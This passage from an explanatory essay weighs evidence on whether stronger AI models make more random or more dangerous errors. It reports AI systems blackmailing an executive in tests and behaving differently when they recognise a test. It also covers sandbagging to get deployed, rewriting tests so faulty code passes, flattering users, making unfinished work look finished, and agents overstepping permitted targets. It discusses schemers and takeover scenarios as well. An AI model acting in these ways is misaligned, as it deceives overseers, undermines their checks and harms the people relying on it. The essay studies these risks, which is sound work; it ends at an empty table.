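Another difficulty with all the behavioural tests is that a model may recognise a test. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that it was in a test. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use. Bad behaviour in a test can be just as hard to interpret. In a simulated copy of the hacking incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

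A model may also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. In one experiment that Summerfield's team describes, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research, and learned that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. An assessor who saw only the scores would have called it incompetent. The inability argument is that a system is safe because it can't do the harm in question. Sandbagging is the most awkward case for this argument, because the evidence for inability comes from tests the system could fail on purpose.

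### Reading too much into behaviour, or too little

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI warn against treating such experiments as proof that models scheme. They compare the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and her trainers thought she had invented a phrase. The excitement lasted until the psychologist Herb Terrace filmed every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim may just have learned that signing a lot brought food and tickling sooner.

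The trainers had collected impressive anecdotes without asking how often they would happen by chance. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming, where researchers also describe models as having intentions before testing for them. They point out that in some experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then report that it did. Such a result shows what the model can do when pushed, but is much weaker evidence of its propensity, meaning what it tends to do unprompted. They take the danger seriously and want experiments to include control conditions and a simpler explanation to test against. DeepMind's version of the shutdown test, in which the order came after the work was done, is a good example of such a control.

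Brennan warns of the opposite mistake, which is to see a model do something stupid and assume it can't do better. Models make up facts, for example, partly because training rewards lucky guesses but not "I don't know". They flatter users because the people who rate their answers tend to prefer agreement. A coding agent that rewrites a test so faulty code passes may be able to fix the code, but training rewarded it for passing tests. In each case the model learned a slightly wrong goal, which extra ability alone would not correct. An observer who sees only clumsiness will underestimate what the model could do.

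One reader objected that if every departure from ideal behaviour counts as misalignment, the word no longer refers specifically to the alarming prospect of a machine that acts as an enemy. A habit of guessing is indeed less dangerous than that, since it doesn't involve resisting correction or planning ahead. But Brennan is right about the fix, because an engineer who wants a model to stop inventing facts has to change what training rewards, whether or not anyone calls the habit a goal.

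## Do the errors of stronger models become more random?

A model that fails differently on each run is less likely to be pursuing a goal than one that fails the same way every time, though consistent failure doesn't prove that a model has a goal. Takeover scenarios depend on consistent failures, because a system whose goals kept changing would have trouble carrying out a long plan. If errors become more random as models improve, those scenarios become less likely, and disasters that resemble industrial accidents make up a larger share of the risk.

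### The hot mess survey

In *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher now at Anthropic, argued that fears of a misaligned superintelligence assume, without saying so, that it would be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. But people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, sabotage their own plans all the time. Sohl-Dickstein thought that when language models did something strange, the cause was usually a small detail of the prompt's wording or the random numbers used in generating the answer, and almost never a rival goal.

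To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards doctorates, most with experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how far each one acts on a single consistent set of goals and avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants the hypothesis. The entities that one group thought more intelligent were the ones the other group thought less coherent, and this held among living creatures, institutions and AI models.

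This is thin evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein says. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have meant different things by it. A thermostat looks more coherent than Google partly because its goal is simple. People may also judge a clever creature incoherent because they can't follow its plans.

Another of Sohl-Dickstein's caveats matters more for safety. A system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability directed at the same goal. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the share falls from 80 to 30 per cent, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 30. A system could therefore become less coherent and more dangerous at the same time. One online commenter gave the example of orcas trying to found a civilisation, for whom humans would be a greater obstacle than a nematode worm, even if the worm is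 more coherent.

### Bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) measured coherence rather than relying on opinions about it. They asked a model the same question many times and split its error into bias, the part that repeats in the same direction, and variance, the part that differs between attempts.

Suppose the right answer is the number *y*. The model's answer *f* changes from run to run and has the average *m*. Each miss is then the sum of two distances:

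f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(f − y)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Over many runs, the middle term averages to zero, because the answers lie above their own average as much as below it. The average of the first term is the variance, and the last term is the square of the bias. So

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance ÷ error

Three simple models show how this works when the right answer is 0.

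| The model's answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the correct answer is 0, the model that always answers 1 and the model that alternates between +1 and −1 are never right and have the same total error. But averaging many answers would give the correct result only for the alternating model.

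Statisticians usually apply this split to a model they train repeatedly, but Hägele and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and repeat the question. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of the formula that compares the probabilities a model gives each option, and they report that two other versions gave similar results. For coding tasks, they run a set of tests on the model's program and score each test as passed or failed.

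When a single test is scored pass or fail, the error incoherence always equals the pass rate. If a program passes in 20 of 30 runs, the error is 1/3, the squared bias is 1/9 and the variance is 2/9, so the error incoherence is 2/3. A model that improved from passing half the time to passing nine times in ten would fail only a fifth as often, but its error incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Across many tests, error incoherence stays low only if most failures come from tests that the model nearly always fails.

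### Longer reasoning

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models of up to 32 billion parameters. All of these models are now well behind the best. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real software bugs to fix (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times.

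The clearest result is that a model's errors were more incoherent on groups of questions that it reasoned about for longer on average. The same was true of coding tasks that took more actions. The evidence is weaker for the multiple-choice safety questions, because the paper leaves out the sets that showed no noticeable trend. In its most striking example, chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a question about being disconnected and switched between two answers almost every time.

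Error incoherence did not have to rise on harder tasks, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In the single-test case, a lower pass rate means lower error incoherence. Some readers thought the result was trivial, since everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but they were treating every mistake as random.

Difficulty could still explain it if hard questions both take longer and leave models guessing. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split each model's answers to the same science question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error incoherence but was about as accurate as the shorter half. They found the same result on coding tasks when they split the runs by number of actions.

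This comparison reduces the influence of the question but doesn't remove it. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument could plausibly support, but several that a long argument could. On those questions, answers reached by long arguments would vary more, whichever model gave them.

Longer reasoning alone probably doesn't cause the incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets them think for longer, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model that spends unusually long on a question without a larger budget may do so because it is already confused.

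### Larger models

The results on size are much less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of general-knowledge questions. On the easy questions, their remaining errors also became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. This happened because bias fell at a similar rate in every group as the models grew, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

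According to the abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM, who wrote the 2026 critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, calls this selective, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the count depends on how one weighs the experiments, and pointed to a summary in which incoherence rises robustly in two of three settings. But one of those two is the 2023 survey of human opinion, and the other is an experiment with tiny models built for the purpose. Results were mixed in the third setting, the only one that uses actual language models. RobertM has the stronger argument on this point, although the data also fit Sohl-Dickstein's more careful claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

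Even if each model's answers varied more between runs, different models could still be inconsistent on the same hard questions, so their failures would not necessarily be independent. Hägele and colleagues cite research in which larger models tended to make more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

### A toy optimiser

In the experiment with tiny models, Hägele and colleagues tested whether a system first learns the right goal or the ability to pursue it. The task was like moving a ball to the lowest point of a long, narrow valley, but in four dimensions instead of two. A simple program did this by taking small downhill steps of fixed length. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its runs and trained models of between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each next step. They then let each model follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps from thousands of starting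 points. The bias was how far these runs ended from the lowest point on average, and the variance was how much the endpoints scattered.

Bias and variance both fell as the models got larger, but bias fell much faster. The paper concludes that the models learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same happened in powerful AI, its remaining failures would mostly be mistakes in pursuing the right goal.

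RobertM objected that the smaller models' bias came from a lack of ability. After a certain number of steps, they could no longer follow the right path and got stuck, but they had no preference for where they stopped. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he was confused by this distinction between ability and propensity, since a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way.

A bias-variance split can't distinguish a catastrophe of competence from one of incompetence, because it measures where a model's answers fall, not what causes them. For example, a hospital model that misreads the same label every time and a drone that targets people in hats both have a large bias, but only the hospital model would do less harm if it saw better.

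The variance in the toy experiment also has a different source from the variance in the rest of the paper. The tiny models always took their most likely prediction, so their variance came from different starting points, not from chance. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a model can stay on course, but weaker evidence about whether a language model would answer differently if asked again.

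Hägele and colleagues also tested ensembling, which combines several attempts into one answer. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. An agent often can't use this method because it can't undo an action and try again.

### From random errors to industrial accidents

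In the blog post accompanying their paper, Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The most basic objection is that error incoherence measures the share of a system's error that comes from variance, not how often the system fails or how much harm it does. A nearly perfect model can score high because the little error that remains is random, while a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero. RobertM asks why anyone should be reassured that a superintelligent system's tiny error consists mostly of variance. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this would be a much better position, because any unwanted goal would differ between copies of the system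 and change over time.

Randomness in errors helps against scenarios such as Cotra's and *AI 2027*, in which many copies of one model work together, because this would be difficult if each copy pursued a different goal. But it helps little where one success is enough. Suppose a model attempts something terrible in one run out of a hundred and behaves perfectly in the others. If researchers score each run as good or bad, the model's error incoherence is 0.99, although the one bad run might be a determined and skilful attack.

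A model whose behaviour varies between runs can still pursue a goal persistently within one run, as in Anthropic's hacking incidents. Claude Mythos 5 went ahead with its plan in about 45 per cent of the restarted runs, which is an error incoherence of 0.55 if scored in the same way, but it had pursued its assigned goal very persistently in the original run. One of the paper's authors accepted this distinction in the comments on RobertM's post, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured.

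RobertM also says the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want, so its errors would be measured as bias. He is right if the schemer misbehaves while researchers are measuring it. But a model of Hubinger's Pascal type would give the right answers until it had a chance to gain something by giving wrong ones, so its measured error would come only from honest mistakes.

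Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes to act at random, as a poker player does when deciding whether to bluff. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the paper's scores are based on outcomes. A system that reached the same forbidden result by a different route each time would still have a large bias, provided the researchers scored the result.

### How hard is it to build a consistent optimiser?

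The authors did not test why errors become more random, but they suggest a reason. A language model is a dynamical system, so each word or action changes its state and affects what comes next. Small deviations accumulate unless something corrects them. Only a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems steadily pursue a fixed goal, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort.

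RobertM left the answer to Claude Opus 4.5, which replied that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, and developers have built those. Training is a directed search, so we can't infer much about whether it will produce a property from how rare that property is among all possible systems. Sohl-Dickstein agreed with Claude and said his point was that developers have to work hard for every property they want, including good aims.

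The remaining disagreement is about where that work is going. AI companies are spending heavily to make models complete long tasks, which critics regard as training them to be coherent. Sohl-Dickstein says the companies are reducing total error without trying to change its split between bias and variance. Both can be true. An agent that completes a week-long project has to pursue the same goal all week, however random its rare failures are, and a takeover would depend on the same ability.

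The strongest reason for caution about the paper's conclusion is in the paper. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, since everyone wants correct answers to science questions. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the second gap would come to account for most of the error as more capable models reduce the rest. The coding models that Greenblatt caught making unfinished work look finished may be an example, as may the paperclip machine. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more research on badly chosen training goals, as would many people worried about takeover.

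One commenter partly defended the paper by connecting it to an older dispute. Soares expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than good aims do. If he is right, a capable system's failures in unfamiliar situations should be consistent, like those of the agent that followed its bot to the wrong spheres, so inconsistent failures would be evidence against him. The commenter called the paper's evidence extremely weak but was glad that somebody had found a way to study the question, which seems fair.

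### What the authors revised

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and the team rewrote parts of it. The post now explains that the measure concerns the makeup of a model's errors, not how often it fails. It describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, and calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future accidents. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* also uses the term "error-incoherence", where the abstract in the conference listing has "incoherence".

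Sohl-Dickstein stood by the larger claim. He argues that trends measured in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and he trusts them more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence. That preference is reasonable when the trend is clear. The trend with length is fairly clear, but predicting superintelligence would mean extending the trend with size, which is not.

Another response, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), accepts the finding about length but says that "incoherence" combines three different faults. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it could easily have found, or understand everything and still choose badly. The post predicts that lost instructions account for most of the effect, and proposes repeating the important information just before the decision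 to see whether the failures stop. Nobody had run that experiment on the paper's own data, but the fading effect of Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 fits the prediction, as does Summer Yue's explanation of her deleted email.

### Reliability in newer agents

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the hot mess measurements on the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study of agents built on 15 models. The study first appeared in February 2026, and its final version includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The oldest models date from early 2024.

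They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a good average is not enough. Their twelve measures fall under four headings:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
- Robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data arrive in a new format or someone rewords the request.
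- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

The agents made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark tau-bench. To measure the consistency of outcomes, the researchers take an agent's success rate *p* on each task, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average the results across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for it. One that succeeds in four of the five attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

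Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability (an average that leaves out safety) improved much less. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because browsing the open web gives agents many more ways to go wrong. Outcome consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. They handled broken tools well, but a harmless rewording of the request could still make some of them do worse. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

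Robustness, safety and the match between confidence and success generally improved with model size, while consistency often got worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, and so vary more between runs. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an online table of results, supports this for the steps that agents take. The three most consistent agents complete only 20 to 35 per cent of the tasks, while the fourth completes 71.5 per cent. The fourth agent's outcomes are as consistent as those of the most consistent agent (both score 0.70), but the order of its steps varies more. This variation makes an agent harder to audit, but not necessarily more likely to fail.

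Consistency also depends heavily on the task. In Princeton's online scores, GPT-5.5 gets 0.61 for consistency on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

The comparison between old and new models is not quite even. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to zero where they could. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so they ran with their usual randomness, which may explain some of the inconsistency of newer agents. The study also used only two benchmarks and one harness for each, and another harness might have produced more consistent agents.

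The two studies measure different things, so the Princeton results do not confirm that stronger models are becoming a hot mess. Error incoherence depends only on the makeup of the errors, whereas outcome consistency also depends on the successes. Three invented agents, scored on whether they complete each task, show how much the two measures can differ.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Error incoherence |
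|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Has a 60 per cent chance of completing any task | 60% | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Has a 90 per cent chance of completing any task | 90% | 0.64 | 0.9 |

If an agent's chance of success on every task rose from 60 to 90 per cent, it would become much more consistent by the Princeton measure, and its errors would become more incoherent by Hägele's. Its owner would see fewer failures but would be no better at predicting which task would fail next.

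## Do stronger models cause fewer serious mistakes, or more?

An agent whose success rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent fails a quarter as often. Its owner will probably then give it more tasks, and more important ones. The danger from mistakes therefore depends on whether the agent's error rate falls faster than the number and importance of its tasks grow.

### Errors, actions and damage

The harm to expect from mistakes over a year is the product of three quantities:

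expected harm = number of consequential actions × error rate × average harm per error

Suppose AI systems take one million consequential actions a year, and one in a million goes seriously wrong. We should expect one serious error a year. If better models cut the error rate to one in ten million, and people trust them with a hundred million actions a year, we should expect ten serious errors a year, even though each action is ten times less likely to go seriously wrong.

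Exposure is the number of consequential actions AI systems take multiplied by the damage each could do. Expected harm stays level if the error rate falls by the same factor as exposure rises. If the error rate falls tenfold, AI systems can take ten times as many actions before expected harm increases. If each error also does twice as much damage, they can take only five times as many.

This formula leaves out the mistakes that people would have made. If people would otherwise have carried out the same hundred million actions, with an error rate of one in a million, they would have made 100 serious errors, and handing the work to AI prevents 90 of them. AI mistakes can therefore become more common while the total number of serious mistakes falls. If nobody would have done the work otherwise, all 10 of the AI's errors are additional.

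An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. Many lost parcels don't add up to a catastrophe, so to estimate the chance of one, we should count only actions in the few settings where a single error could be fast, far-reaching, irreversible and unchecked. If the total chance of disaster across those settings is 1 in 10,000 a year, and people then use a system that is ten times safer in a hundred times as many such settings, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000 a year.

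### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis provide some of the best data on this question, because regulators require companies to report crashes and because human drivers cover the same streets. According to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 per cent fewer, or roughly 180 crashes instead of the 1,020 or so expected of human drivers over the same distance. The cars were also involved in 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

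The human figure comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same cities, on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this figure towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises it to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, by a government estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

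An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Overall, the cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's own data through June 2026 show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different period and a different kind of crash.

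Waymo's advantage over human drivers has stayed almost constant as its mileage has grown. Waymo reported an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes in an earlier update, when its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction for the 220 million miles driven by the end of March. These figures are running totals, so a recent change in the crash rate would take time to appear. The cars drove about 50 million more miles in the following three months. At their average rate, they would have had about 34 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 190 for human drivers.

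So the number of people hurt in crashes involving Waymo's cars keeps rising, but the total number hurt on the roads should fall as long as the rides replace human driving. People may travel more if rides are cheap, but with an 82 per cent lower rate of injury crashes, they would have to travel more than five times as far before the number of those crashes returned to its old level.

This record covers ordinary conditions on familiar roads. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. Freeways have proved harder. According to Fortune, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries, and it paused driverless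 freeway rides nationwide.

Like the hospital's copies of one model, Waymo's cars share the same flaws because they run the same software. Waymo can take its whole fleet off the freeways in a day, but an earthquake or a faulty software update could affect thousands of cars before the company acted. The cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles but have encountered few such events, so their average crash rate is a poor guide to the risk these events pose.

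### Why authority grows with ability

Software agents have also become better at staying within their instructions. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to a better understanding of what users intend.

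If agents improved that much in real use, people could give them much more work before the danger from overreach returned to its old level. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and an agent can make many other mistakes. OpenAI also tells customers in the announcement that they can delegate tasks to the new model with more confidence. This is how a lower error rate leads people to delegate more, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

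Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes this process as one of three reasons why danger grows with ability. The other two are that systems with stronger hidden reasoning are more likely to end up deceiving their developers without anyone noticing, and that more capable systems are better at sabotage, escape and taking power. Those two don't apply to a system that is honestly trying to do its job, but this process does, because it concerns what people do. People currently keep AI out of most high-stakes work, limit what it can touch and check its output where an error would be serious, mostly because the systems aren't good enough for anything else. Once the systems are good enough, running them at a massive scale without supervision will be very productive, and people will probably do it.

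More capable systems also attempt harder things. A system that can run a laboratory can ruin an experiment, unlike one that can only summarise research papers. When it becomes reliable at routine experiments, its owners will want it to try new ones, where it is less reliable. Some writers call the difference between what a system can set in motion and what it can do reliably an "incompetence gap". They expect this gap to remain even in systems far more intelligent than people, because those systems will also work at the edge of their abilities. Their errors might then be too advanced for any person to recognise.

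Some critics expect a sufficiently intelligent system to make almost no mistakes, because it could simulate the results of a plan before acting and test the simulation against the evidence. Others argue that any system able to threaten the world would notice after a few failures that it was overconfident, and correct for it. That is reasonable to expect for frequent, minor errors, but less reassuring for a new technology or a first war, where the first serious error might be catastrophic. The first highly capable systems might also need many more examples than a person does to learn the same lesson.

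But the gap need not grow. A system that recognises the limits of its ability can stop and ask for help, and its owners can restrict it to work it has mastered. Current models are not good at recognising their limits. The Princeton reliability study found newer agents no better than older ones at predicting which web-browsing tasks they would fail. The best models also fall short at some work that people would like to give them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees, though a manager who judged them by their examination scores would expect more.

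### When people stop looking

The error rate that matters is the rate after people have checked the work. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one action in 1,000, and a careful reviewer catches nine out of ten of them. An error then gets through in one action in 10,000. If a new model makes a fifth as many serious errors but the company removes the reviewer, an error gets through in one action in 5,000, which is twice as often.

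Reviewers who keep their jobs may also become less effective as errors become rarer. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. If reviewers missed an AI system's errors at these rates, a fiftyfold fall in its error rate, from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, would reduce the errors that got past them only about twelvefold, from 3.5 to 0.3 per hundred actions.

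People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

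These radiologists were qualified to disagree with the machine and had the scan in front of them. The experiment therefore suggests that requiring a person to approve each decision removes fewer errors than that person's ability alone would lead one to expect. It doesn't measure what happens over years of work with a system that is nearly always right, when a doctor might learn its weaknesses or stop looking closely.

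### The half-life of an AI agent

Many of the tasks people now give to agents take hours, and an agent can fail at any point. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would take, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security.

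An agent that succeeds half the time is no use for a job where errors are dangerous. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how short a task must be for the agent to be reliable. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each further horizon, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life. For a task of length *t* and a horizon of *h*,

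chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete half of all 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. A version of the paper published by Forethought, a research organisation, suggests why this might happen. If failing any step of a task ends the attempt, a task with twice as many steps gives the agent twice as many chances to fail.

To find the longest task an agent can complete with probability *p*, we rearrange the formula:

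t = h × log₂(1/p)

For 99 per cent reliability, the logarithm is about 0.0145. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would therefore be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes, and 99.9 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 1.4 minutes.

In May 2026, METR's tasks could reliably measure horizons of up to 16 hours. By November, when METR published its next update, the best models had gone well beyond that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon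 is 40 hours, Ord's formula gives a horizon of about 35 minutes at 99 per cent reliability and 3.5 minutes at 99.9 per cent.

### Evidence against a constant hazard

Ord has since given up the constant hazard. On 4 February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explained that a new analysis of METR's data had changed his mind. It used the Weibull distribution, a standard formula for lifetimes, which adds a number *k* to describe how the hazard changes:

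chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, and if *k* is less than 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* below 1, most had one around 0.6, and *k* changed little as models improved. For people, *k* was about 0.37.

For a given time horizon, an agent with a declining hazard would complete more very long tasks than one with a constant hazard, but fewer short ones. With a 40-hour horizon, it would complete about 35 per cent of 80-hour tasks, compared with 25 per cent under a constant hazard.

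| Assumption | Longest task at 99% reliability | Longest task at 99.9% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 16-hour horizon, constant hazard | 14 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 40-hour horizon, constant hazard | 35 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 40-hour horizon, declining hazard (*k* = 0.6) | 2 minutes | 3 seconds |

METR fits a different curve, which matches the data about as well as the Weibull does. Ord notes that METR's curve makes the 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long, or some 40 minutes in this example. The data can't yet show which curve is right. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects these horizons to grow at about the same pace as the 50 per cent ones.

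Part of the declining hazard may come from differences between tasks. METR makes six attempts at each task. An agent running GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every such task had been a coin toss, only about 3 per cent would have had the same result six times in a row, so the agent was evidently suited to some tasks and not to others. Averaging the two kinds together makes the hazard appear to fall, because the agent fails the unsuitable tasks early, even if it never becomes more careful. Anyone deploying an agent can therefore test for the tasks it always fails and withhold them.

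Human working time is also a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If the hazard were constant, an agent would fail about 15 times as often on a 30-minute task as on a 2-minute one, but on Fithian's curve the two failure rates are almost equal. Cutting a half-hour job into shorter pieces may therefore do little to make each piece more reliable.

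The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons are far shorter in ordinary work than on benchmarks. At 80 per cent reliability, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

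### How fast can use grow?

The same formulas give a rough break-even rate for software agents. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. The failure rate on a short task of fixed length would then fall about tenfold a year under a constant hazard, but only about fourfold with *k* at 0.6. Total failures would rise if the number of these tasks given to agents grew by more than about tenfold a year in the first case, or fourfold in the second.

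If people instead give agents tasks that are ten times as long, the failure rate per task doesn't fall, because the agents are working as close to their limit as before. The danger shrinks only if people keep agents on work well within their horizon.

METR counts tasks that agents fail to complete. Most of these failures are harmless, such as a program that does not run, but deleting a hospital's records would be a disaster. The share of failures that are serious depends mainly on what the agent can access. Letting an agent change a live database may therefore increase the expected harm even if the agent fails less often.

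| Field | Error rate | Exposure | Likely effect on serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
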